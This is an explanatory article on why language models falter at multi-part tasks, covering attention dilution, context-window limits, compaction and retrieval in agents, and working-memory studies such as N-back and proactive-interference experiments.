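# Why language models struggle with multi-part tasks: context limits, working memory and many interacting variables

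## How a language model stores and uses information during a task

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Many of these tasks have several parts that must agree. Planning a journey, keeping accounts and repairing a program with many files all require keeping track of facts, noticing when one changes, and updating everything that depends on it. Language models do this less reliably than their skill at single hard problems would suggest, and researchers have spent several years studying why.

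Models can be less reliable at these tasks and still do them well. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The same month, Anthropic presented a working prototype operating system that Claude Fable 5.2 had built in eight days with over 1,000 AI agents, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Yet the article on the Riemann proof raises the possibility that models this good at mathematics would still struggle to plan a wedding. No single step in planning a wedding is hard, but there are a great many steps and they keep affecting each other.

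### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the website AI Toolbox, a token averages about 0.555 of a word on recent Claude models. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Researchers call the running vector at each position in the text the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the stack again, so an answer of 500 tokens ordinarily takes about 500 passes.

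Positions exchange information through attention. As Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, explains, the current position gives every earlier position a score, the model turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and it then takes the weighted average of what the earlier positions contain. The usual rule for turning scores into weights is the softmax:

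$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of position $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a model is about to write the price of a hotel, and three earlier positions hold hotel prices. If the right one scores 4 and the other two score 2, the right one gets 79% of the weight. With twenty other prices scoring 2 instead of two, its share drops to 27%, even though its score is still 4. This example shows that items compete for weight, but it doesn't show how often real models go wrong, because training can widen the gap between the scores. A layer also runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own scores, and a few heads often have most of the effect on a given task.

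Some models run vectors through some of the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, a technique called "recurrent depth". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses it, and OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited its extent. The basic account still applies because, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do.

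### Four places where information can sit

A language model's weights are numbers set during training, and a large model has billions of them. They hold general knowledge, such as the fact that Prague lies between Vienna and Berlin. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as the model's long-term memory. They don't change during an ordinary task, so a message that a hotel is full isn't stored in them.

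That message goes into the context window, the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can take into account at once. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, or roughly 555,000 words, according to *Context windows* in Anthropic's developer documentation. Instructions, documents, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies all take up space in the window. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) describes attention over this text as a temporary memory that the model searches by content, and adds that models with long windows often fail to use their full nominal capacity.

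A model also stores information in its activations, the numbers that its layers compute during a pass. These can hold a conclusion that appears nowhere in the text. Later tokens can use that conclusion through attention, but only in layers above the one where it emerged. If a result emerges at layer 40, the first 40 layers of the next token cannot use it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) illustrates the problem with a man who takes his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Asked about footwear, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash took the word to mean a river bank. Asked next whether the man would find a cash machine there, it answered that this was highly likely. Experiments on a smaller model, Gemma2-9B, suggest that this can happen because the river meaning becomes dominant only in deep layers, too late for the shallow layers that process the following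 words. Newer models make this particular mistake much less often.

A model can still do a good deal using only its activations. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026; "CoT" is chain of thought) roughly estimates that Astra, without writing out any reasoning first, correctly answers about half of the questions that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

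The fourth place a model stores information is text it writes for its own later use. Thinking tokens, also called chain of thought, are intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer and can read back. Files and notes serve the same purpose over longer stretches of work. Writing helps because a result from the model's later layers becomes a token, which re-enters at the first layer, so every layer can use it. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* describes a proof by Haotian Ye and colleagues that written steps in effect turn one large problem into a sequence of smaller ones, which extends the range of problems a model can in principle solve. Ye cautioned that the proof does not show whether a given trained model will solve them.

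A model doesn't always use what it has written down. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Thinking to pick a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The model chose 42 in its thinking tokens. The user guessed 60 and then 42, and the model answered "lower" to the second guess, even though its chosen number was still in the input. In other systems, the number might not have been in the input. Anthropic's software removes the thinking from previous turns to save space on older Claude models, but keeps it by default on newer ones.

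### Tools and agents

A tool is a program, such as a web search, calculator or booking system, that a model can use by writing a request in a set format. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it takes actions, receives the results and continues towards a goal.

In a short chat, most of the text may come from the user, but after some hours of work an agent's context consists largely of its own requests, the results that came back and its remarks about them. All of these count towards the limit. When the history grows too long, the software can apply compaction, which replaces it with a summary so that the agent can continue. The agent can then no longer use details missing from the summary unless it saved them in a file or can look them up again. A saved file stays outside the window until the agent opens it,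 so the agent can still repeat a mistake that it wrote a note to prevent.

### Working memory in people and in models

In psychology, working memory is the ability to hold a few items in mind and do something with them. De Langis and colleagues split it into two components, storing relevant information and transforming or updating it. People have limited storage and can repeat only about seven digits in order after hearing or seeing them, or about five in reverse.

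The comparison with a language model is odd because the digits disappear for a person, while the whole list stays in the model's input, where attention can reach any part of it at every step. Gong concludes that, since nothing is forgotten, any limit must arise when the model retrieves an earlier item and uses it to decide.

De Langis and colleagues found evidence of this in digit tests on six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families, all released in 2024. When asked to repeat 50 digits in order, every model was right at least 99% of the time. When asked to reverse just 15, the best model (Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters) was right 83% of the time, and the smaller Qwen2 model was never right. These are old models, and one that could first write the digits out with numbered positions would probably do much better. But all 15 digits were still in the context, so the gap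 between the two tasks must come from how the models handled the digits rather than from losing them.

Writers on AI disagree about which part of a model to call working memory. Anthropic uses the term for the context window. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls the window a "passive, read-only buffer" and reserves "working memory" for mechanisms that actively manage what is in it. The survey's usage is closer to the term's meaning in psychology, because the window only stores information. The model manipulates that information in its activations and in the text it writes. For a model, then, "working memory" best describes how well it keeps a few items available and uses them. A standard model has no separate working-memory component that an engineer could enlarge.

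### A trip to three cities, and what it demands

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to plan nine nights in Vienna, Prague and Berlin, from 1 to 10 June, for at most 1,800 euros. She has a ticket for a concert in Vienna on 2 June and a dinner with a friend in Berlin on 9 June. The agent settles on three nights in each city, in that order, and starts booking. Halfway through, the friend moves the dinner to 5 June.

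Part of the difficulty is the amount of text. Timetables, hotel pages and cancellation terms can run to hundreds of pages, and the Prague hotel's rule against refunds in the last week before arrival may appear in a single sentence. Even if that sentence is clear, the agent has to find it and connect it with a change of dates mentioned elsewhere.

Similar items in the context can cause errors even when the text is short. These errors are called interference. An agent reading a dozen hotel offers in the same layout may take the price from the wrong one. After the change of plan, the context also contains both "Berlin, 7 to 10 June" and "Berlin, 4 to 7 June", because nothing erases the old dates. Experimenters provoke interference with lures, which are items that would be the right answer if they were in a slightly different position. Gong's test sequences have only 24 letters, four of them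 lures, so a long input cannot explain the mistakes.

The budget poses a different problem because it keeps changing. The agent starts with 1,800 euros, pays 360 for a hotel in Vienna, 330 for one in Prague and 45 for a train, then cancels the Prague hotel in time for a full refund. It has 1,395 euros left, but the only budget figure in the text is the original 1,800. Keeping a value up to date through a series of changes is called state tracking. Mozer and colleagues stress that it differs in kind from looking up an earlier token, which attention does very well. Each new balance depends on the one before, and the number of layers in a model limits how many successive updates it can work through without writing anything down.

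Moving the dinner, by contrast, is a single update, but it affects nearly everything. Berlin now has to come second, from 4 to 7 June, and Prague last. Both hotels need new dates, the train from Vienna goes to a different city, and the journey home starts from Prague. Each of these changes affects the cost. If the only affordable Berlin hotel has no room until 5 June, the traveller could stay a fourth night in Vienna, but that would take a night from one of the other cities and change the total cost again. The agent can't make these choices one at a time, because the best option for each depends on the others.

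A classic logic puzzle isolates this sort of dependence. It describes five houses in 15 sentences, with clues such as "The Englishman lives in the red house", and asks who owns the zebra. In experiments reported by Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 always solved a version with two houses and two attributes for each. It solved 10% of puzzles with four of each and none with five. Today's models are far stronger, but the example still shows that a model can fail at a puzzle whose text takes up only a small part of its context window.

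The agent's own earlier mistakes also cause trouble. If it notes a balance of 1,495 euros instead of 1,395, the trip will end up 100 euros over budget even if every later subtraction is correct. The wrong note looks the same as a correct one when the agent reads it back. Gong prevented this in the letter test by showing the model the correct answers to all the earlier items, which an agent doing a real task doesn't have.

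It is therefore hard to tell from an over-budget itinerary what went wrong. The agent may have missed the refund rule, copied the price of the hotel on the next line, lost count after the cancellation, or moved the Berlin booking without moving the train. To identify the cause, researchers need tests much more artificial than planning a holiday, which increase one demand and keep the others fixed.

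## Long inputs: why text within the limit still gets missed

The agent planning the trip can overlook the Prague hotel's refund rule in two ways. The rule may be outside the context window, where it can't affect anything the model writes, or the model may fail to use it even though it is inside the window.

The context window is a hard limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5 questions about collections of 1,000 documents, totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, and on its own it scored zero. Windows have grown quickly, though, from 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o to a million for Google's Gemini 1.5 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout (Breunig, 2026, *The State of Context Engineering*).

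A large window doesn't guarantee that a model uses all of it well. Llama 4 Maverick, from the same family as Scout, scored only 28.1% on a benchmark with 128,000 tokens of input, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. The input length at which accuracy falls depends on the task. Researchers have identified the tasks where it falls sooner by making a very easy test harder in different ways.

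### Finding one sentence

In the easy test, called "needle in a haystack", the tester plants one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. The question usually repeats some of the needle's words, so the model can find the needle by matching them. Zhang and colleagues report that the strongest models now pass such tests reliably with more than a million tokens.

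In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle. One needle is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to use the fact that Kiasma is in Helsinki. They tested 12 models, all with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens. GPT-4o, one of the best, answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its window.

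Words shared between the question and the text still matter a lot for small models. In tests from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the open model Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. Over the same range, its score on QA-1, a more conventional question-answering test, fell only from 85.2% to 75.4%.

Most of NoLiMa's questions also require outside knowledge, which weakens it as a test of length. A model could fail because it doesn't connect Kiasma with Helsinki. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore asks models to cite the needle as well as answer the question, in texts of up to a million characters. One variant adds a second needle that contradicts common knowledge, which helps show whether an answer came from the text or from the model's weights.

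Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested each question with eight needles (sentences containing the answer), some worded much like the question and others less so. It kept each pair of question and needle the same while adding irrelevant text. In short inputs, the better models could match even the less similar pairs. All 18 models did worse as the input grew, and they declined faster on the less similar pairs. Since the pairs stayed the same, the added text must have caused the decline.

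Chroma sells a database that finds relevant passages for a model, so it benefits if people believe that long inputs are unreliable. That is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, and NoLiMa, from LMU Munich and Adobe Research, supports the same conclusion. Chroma also published its code.

Its next experiment added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic that don't answer the question. The question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle said to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice to write every day, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the input. Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong one confidently. (Similar items can also cause errors when the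 length stays fixed, which is the subject of the next section.)

Chroma then tested models on something closer to ordinary use, with 306 questions about long chat histories. Each history came in a full version, averaging about 113,000 tokens, and a version of about 300 tokens that contained only the relevant parts. Every model did better on the short version. For example, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, Claude Sonnet 4 responded that it couldn't work this out because the history didn't give the dates, although it did. Letting models think before answering improved results on both versions, but they still did better on the short one.

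### How attention gets diluted

One explanation is that softmax divides a fixed total of attention weight among all the tokens a model receives, so a longer input leaves less weight per token on average. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this explanation in May 2025, as The Decoder reported, and recommended trimming irrelevant text.

Suppose that one relevant token has a score 10 above every other token. Among $n$ tokens, its weight is

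$$w = \frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + (n-1)}$$

Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the relevant token easily outweighs 999 others, but not 999,999.

| Tokens in the input | Weight of the relevant token | Lead in score needed for a weight of 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.9 |

Models may avoid this problem in practice. As the last column shows, the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the length to keep the weight the same, so a thousand times more text requires a lead of about 17 instead of 10. Training can produce heads with larger leads, and a model has many heads in many layers. If one head gives the relevant token too little weight, another may give it nearly all of its weight. Even a weight of 0.02 may be enough, because the contributions of a million unrelated tokens can partly cancel out, leaving a small signal from the relevant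 token that later layers can amplify.

Some of Chroma's results don't fit the simple calculation either. Shuffling the haystack's sentences helped all 18 models find the needle more often, although the number of tokens was the same. Chroma also found that distractors did more damage in long inputs, the opposite of what the calculation predicts. Four distractors scoring 2 below the relevant token would cut its weight from 0.96 to 0.63 among 1,000 tokens, but only from 0.18 to 0.16 among 100,000. Weight isn't the same as accuracy, so these results don't refute dilution, but they do mean that the table above can't be used to work out a model's error rate.

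### Finding the text and still getting the answer wrong

Dilution would make a sentence harder to find. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail even when they can find everything they need, in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put all the necessary facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

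The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, then that it didn't have the value of x2 and so couldn't determine x3.

They also masked the filler, so that every filler token received an attention weight of exactly zero and the relevant tokens competed for attention with no more tokens than in a short input. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 still fell from 97% to 47% when 30,000 masked tokens separated the list from the question, so dilution by filler can't explain the drop.

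The facts were still far from the question, however. Models encode the position of every token, and Du and colleagues link their result to earlier work that attributes such failures to a bias in the token positions used in training. Query-guided modulation, which adjusts the position encoding to suit the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000 tokens, which supports the idea that position matters. But the same method scored 56.5% at 4,000 tokens, so most of the loss with length remained.

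Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the larger models in the study were much steadier. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the three numbers correctly every time, even with 30,000 blank spaces. Du and colleagues couldn't mask tokens inside these closed models, but distance itself is probably a much smaller problem for today's best models than the masking experiment alone suggests.

Du and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They had the model copy out the relevant facts, then gave it only those facts and the question in a new, short prompt. When the original input was 26,250 tokens long, this raised the accuracy of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 percentage points on a different test, where it had less room to improve. The remedy works only if the model copies out the right facts, and some tasks have far too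 many to copy.

### Questions that depend on most of the text

Zhang and colleagues compared tasks by how the necessary work grows with the input. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model needs only one fact however long the text is, but to add up the cost of a trip it needs every booking. In OOLONG, a benchmark from 2025, the model must categorize nearly every entry in a list and then answer a question about the totals, so doubling the entries doubles the work. Zhang and colleagues also made a version called OOLONG-Pairs, in which the answer depends on pairs of entries. A list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs, and doubling the list roughly quadruples that number.

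GPT-5 did well at finding needles across the lengths tested, but scored 44% on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100 with only 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of its window. That score is F1, which falls when an answer leaves out correct items or includes wrong ones. A claim that a model "handles" a certain number of tokens therefore means little unless it includes the task.

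Newer models do much better on at least one test of this kind. In GraphWalks, a model is given a long list of links between randomly named nodes and must follow the links outward from one node, step by step. Agentpedia, summarising Anthropic's system card from June 2026, lists an F1 score of 91.1 for Claude Mythos 5 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Any general claim from the 2025 studies that models cannot combine facts across hundreds of thousands of tokens is therefore out of date.

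These results don't show whether the other weaknesses remain. GraphWalks spells each node's name the same way every time, so it doesn't cover the indirect connections that NoLiMa tests. And as Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input also contains a larger graph, so the task gets harder as well as longer. Another part of GraphWalks helps to separate these effects, because the model only has to list the nodes that link directly to a given one. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on this part at a million tokens, so it can evidently find links almost anywhere in its window. Its score drops more when it has to follow several links in succession.

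Companies now give long-context tests less prominence. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares that model with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon in areas including coding, science and office work, but it has no dedicated long-context test. The table's tests of long coding projects require a model to use a lot of text, although a model could fail them for many reasons other than missing part of that text.

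### What agents do when the window fills

A long job can easily exceed a million tokens. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 stays focused "across millions of tokens" and uses its own notes to improve its results. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model's context window holds one million tokens, so during a job of several million, some of the earlier text must be outside the window.

Keeping the history short also saves money, because an agent's model has to take in that history again at every step. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $8 per million input tokens, a full window costs $8 per step, or 20 cents if the software can reuse stored computations from the previous step.

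The usual solution is compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Zhang and colleagues write that this presumes some early details can safely be forgotten. But the importance of those details may become clear only later. A summary of the trip might keep "Prague hotel, 4 to 7 June, 330 euros" and leave out the refund rule, since nothing depended on the rule at the time. When the friend later moves the dinner, the agent needs the rule but has no sign that it ever existed.

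Summaries can also preserve mistakes. Breunig calls an error that enters the context and keeps influencing the model "context poisoning". His favourite example is Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the original *Pokémon Red*, in which a thirsty guard blocks the player's way. The model spent many hours looking for tea to give him, but the guard wants tea only in the 2004 remake and a different drink in the original. A summary that listed "find the tea" as the next goal would have carried the error forward without the evidence that might have exposed it.

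Compaction still helps a lot. On the questions about 1,000 documents, an agent that repeatedly summarised what it had read scored 70.5%, compared with zero for GPT-5 alone. The agent might have scored higher with a better summariser, since Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money.

Retrieval keeps the original text outside the window and brings in only the passages that look relevant. The software may rank passages by the words they share with a query, or convert both into vectors to compare their meanings, as Chroma's database does. If it ranks by shared words, a search for "Helsinki" won't find a sentence about Kiasma, which is the weakness NoLiMa tests. An agent that searched by shared words scored 51% on the document questions. On OOLONG, where nearly every entry matters, it scored 38%, slightly below GPT-5 reading the whole list.

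Zhang and colleagues proposed a third approach, the recursive language model. The software stores the entire input as a variable in a programming session and gives the model only the input's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that can search the text, split it into pieces, call a language model on each piece, and store and combine the replies. Only a short extract of the code's printed output goes back into the main model's context. To categorise 5,000 entries, for instance, the model can write a loop that makes 5,000 calls, each with a very short input.

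With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls, this system scored 91.3% on the document questions and 56% on OOLONG. It scored 58 on OOLONG-Pairs, and 76 when the calls could make further calls.

Much of the benefit comes from keeping the text out of the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94% on the document questions when it could search the documents in a file, slightly more than the recursive system. But with the same setup it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires reading every entry rather than searching for keywords.

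This recursive approach depends heavily on how well the model writes code and divides up the work. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and its OOLONG score fell from 48% to 26% when its calls could make further calls. Costs also vary widely, because a run that goes badly can keep making calls. Some problems are also hard to divide because their parts depend on each other. On a set of long mathematics problems of this kind, GPT-5.2 solved 26% by itself and 5.6% as a recursive model. With hints about how to split the problems, it solved 32%.

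## The N-back test: finding the right item and misreading it

In Chroma's tests, distractors did more harm in longer inputs, so both similarity and length contributed to the errors. Gong's test, a psychology task called N-back, uses short letter sequences, which makes it possible to study similarity almost by itself. People taking the test see one letter at a time and decide whether it matches the letter N places earlier. Psychologists use it to study working memory because people have to remember the last N letters in order and update that list with every new letter.

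Here is a short example with N = 2:

| Position | Letter | Letter two places back | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | k | none | no match |
| 2 | r | none | no match |
| 3 | t | k | no match |
| 4 | r | r | match |
| 5 | d | t | no match |
| 6 | t | r | no match |

The "t" in position 6 is a lure because the same letter appeared three places back instead of two. Someone who calls it a match has remembered the letter but confused its position.

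Accuracy is a poor way to score this test. If a third of the letters are matches, answering "no match" every time gives an accuracy of 67%. Researchers therefore use a measure of sensitivity called d' ("d-prime"), which compares the share of true matches that someone accepts, $H$, with the share of non-matches that they wrongly accept, $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(50\%)$ is 0 and $z(90\%)$ is about 1.28. Accepting 90% of matches and 10% of non-matches gives a d' of 2.56. Accepting both at the same rate gives a d' of 0, whatever the rate.

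Gong gave the test to 15 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence, and the model had to answer immediately after each letter. The median d' was 2.57 at N = 1, 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. A d' of 2.57 roughly corresponds to accepting 90% of matches and 10% of non-matches, and a d' of 0.52 to accepting 60% of matches and 40% of non-matches. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15.

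Most of the errors involved lures, and people make the same kind of mistake. At N = 2, the median model accepted 79% of lures that were one place off, but only 4% of other non-matches.

### Two explanations for the same mistake

One explanation is imprecise attention. Gong and Zhang proposed this for small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models* (2024). If a model can't sharply separate neighbouring positions, such as two and three letters back, some of its attention weight goes to the wrong position and it reads the letter there.

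The other explanation is interference. *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models mix several recent items in their internal representations, so they have to suppress the irrelevant ones to answer correctly. On this account, a model can attend to the right letter and still answer incorrectly because the other letters affect the decision.

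Both explanations predict that models will accept lures, so we can't tell them apart from the answers alone. Gong therefore looked inside the models for the attention heads that matter most. Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target (the letter N places back), copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer changed.

The most informative errors were misses, where the model rejected a true match. In the median model, the five most important heads attended to the target in most misses, so imprecise attention seems to explain few of them. The heads attended to the wrong place in 16% of misses at N = 2, 7% at N = 3 and 8% at N = 4. When attention was on the target, the heads' output sometimes already pointed to the wrong answer. In other cases it pointed to the right answer, but later layers lost it.

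Qwen2.5-14B is an important exception to these medians, as the five heads were attending elsewhere on 68% of its misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. This may be because larger models spread the task over more heads, so five heads reveal less about what the whole model is doing. Disabling the ten most important heads reduced d' by only about 0.2 in this model, compared with about 1.6 in the smallest Pythia models. Still, the evidence that models find the target and misread it is stronger for small models than for large ones.

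When models accepted lures, they usually attended to a neighbouring letter, typically the lure itself. Gong argues that the heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter, although the pattern looks like imprecise attention. In the table above, they would attend from the "t" in position 6 to the "t" in position 3. This is a reasonable way to look for a match if the model then checks how far back the copy was.

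The models did have this information. Gong trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to tell matches from lures. Given one random match and one random lure at N = 2, the median model's own preference ranked the match higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe did so almost every time, and it identified 95% of the lures that the model had accepted as matches. The information was clearest in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

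A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the probe's results don't prove what caused the errors. Gong tested for the cause by changing the models' computations.

### Sharpening attention and removing the other letters

To sharpen attention, Gong divided the scores of the top three heads by 0.67 before the softmax, which widens a gap of 2 between scores to about 3. This raised d' by a median of only 0.05. When Gong changed every head at once, flattening attention usually worked better than sharpening it.

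To remove interference, Gong found the directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 letters used in the test. For every earlier letter except the target, Gong halved the part of the vector that lies along those directions. This made the letters harder to identify but left the information about their positions intact. The change raised d' by a median of 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 3, Qwen2.5-14B's d' rose from 1.60 to 3.38, above its unaided score of 2.42 on the easier 2-back task. Removing random directions had almost no effect, and removing the target's letter instead made performance collapse.

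Gong explains the difference with a simple model of the decision. Suppose that a true match shifts the decision by $S$, while the other letters shift it by $\beta$. Lures make $\beta$ negative because they push non-matches towards "match". If $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance caused by the other letters, $\sigma_z^2$ is the remaining variance and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the other letters' content removed, then

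$$d' = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

With $S = 3$, $\beta = -1$ and both variances equal to 1, removing none of the unwanted content gives a d' of 1.41 and removing half gives 2.24. Sharpening a few heads raises d' much less, because it removes only the unwanted content that those heads contribute. Under the formula, removing all the unwanted content should work best, with a d' of 3. In the real models, complete removal helped less than removing half, so the formula is incomplete.

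Another problem is that imprecise attention could also explain the gain of 0.60. If attention had landed on a lure by mistake, blurring the lure's letter would help too. The case for interference therefore also depends on the other findings, especially that attention was on target for most misses and that sharpening it did so little. Together, the findings make a good case for interference in the smaller models.

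The intervention can't be built directly into a working model, because it requires knowing the target letter in advance. Xiong and colleagues' method suppresses letter information without this knowledge. When Gong repeated it, the median gain was 0.11.

### Why one layer isn't enough

Imprecise attention was originally an explanation for transformers with a single attention layer, which have a limit of their own. They output a weighted average of what the letters contribute. Suppose the only letters are A and B, which contribute scores of $a$ and $b$, and the model gives equal weight to the two positions it needs to compare. The pairs AA and BB score $a$ and $b$, while AB scores $(a+b)/2$. AB's score always lies between those of the two matching pairs, so no cutoff can accept both matches and reject AB. The model can detect matches only if its attention weights change when the letters are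 the same.

A second layer solves this because the first can copy the letter from N places back into the current position, where the second can compare the two letters. Gong's one-layer models fell from a d' of 2.67 at N = 1 to 2.15 at N = 6, while two-layer models that learned a code for each position scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. Xiong and colleagues also found that a two-layer transformer can learn such tasks perfectly.

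The 15 pretrained models have between 6 and 48 layers, so their architecture doesn't prevent them from doing well. Presumably their training did little to teach them this comparison, since ordinary text rarely depends on whether two letters a fixed distance apart are the same.

### Values that are repeatedly overwritten

Few real tasks involve comparing letters, but many involve values that change. Psychologists call it "proactive interference" when older information gets in the way of newer information in people. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested models for it with a stream of mixed updates to 46 categories, called keys. For example, "visual art: Pollock" was followed later by "visual art: seascape". At the end, the model had to give the latest value for each key.

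As the number of updates per key rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. At first, most wrong answers were earlier values of the right key. With many more updates, models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran another experiment with a fixed input length. All 46 keys received the same number of updates every time, either 125 or 350, and only the number of keys the model had to report changed. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy still fell from nearly 100% when it had to report two keys to less than 5% when it had to report all 46, so input length can't explain the drop.

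The experiment also shows that old values don't always cause errors. The outdated values of those two keys were in the input too, and the model ignored them successfully. The trouble came when it had to keep many keys apart at once. (Reporting more keys also takes a longer answer, which might have contributed.)

Telling models to forget the old values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a question about the current values and an invented reply, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 updates as it normally did with 30 to 45. However, this method makes the model disregard everything before the break, so it could cause errors in a task that still depends on some of the older information.

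Thinking tokens didn't solve the problem either. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that generate thinking tokens before answering, and the thinking version did better in only one case. The thinking versions also reached their output limits at about 100 updates or fewer.

These tests ended in May 2025, but a later study found the same weakness in several newer models. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each key. With 3 values per key, average accuracy was 94% for both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Both questions used the same inputs, so length can't explain the difference in accuracy between them, although it may have contributed to both declines.

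In comparable memory experiments, people usually have the opposite problem from models, where new information disrupts old more than old disrupts new. Wang and Sun also cite research showing that people's recall of the latest value stops getting worse after a certain number of updates. They attribute this to an ability to detach outdated values.

The averages also hide large differences between models. Chattaraj and Raj combined each model's accuracy across all numbers of updates into a score with a maximum of about 188. OpenAI's o1, which generates reasoning before it answers, scored 186 for first values but only 22 for latest values. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 and 170. So at least one model had nearly overcome the problem by the end of 2025. Size alone probably wasn't the reason, since parameter count explained only 6% of the variation in scores for latest values. Wang and Sun had found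 a stronger relationship with size, but among fewer models.

### Did the models understand the task?

A low N-back score may also mean that a model is doing the wrong task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had models write out the earlier letter before judging whether it matched the current one, as in "k and a are different". These answers showed which letter the model was using.

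Qwen 1.5 with 14 billion parameters retrieved the correct letter only 9% of the time at N = 2, because it almost always compared each letter with the one immediately before (1-back). Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters began correctly, then drifted towards 1-back about halfway through the sequence. When Hu and Lewis filled Gemma's history with 1-back answers, it became more likely to keep giving them. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters retrieved the correct letter 99% of the time at N = 2 and 93% at N = 3.

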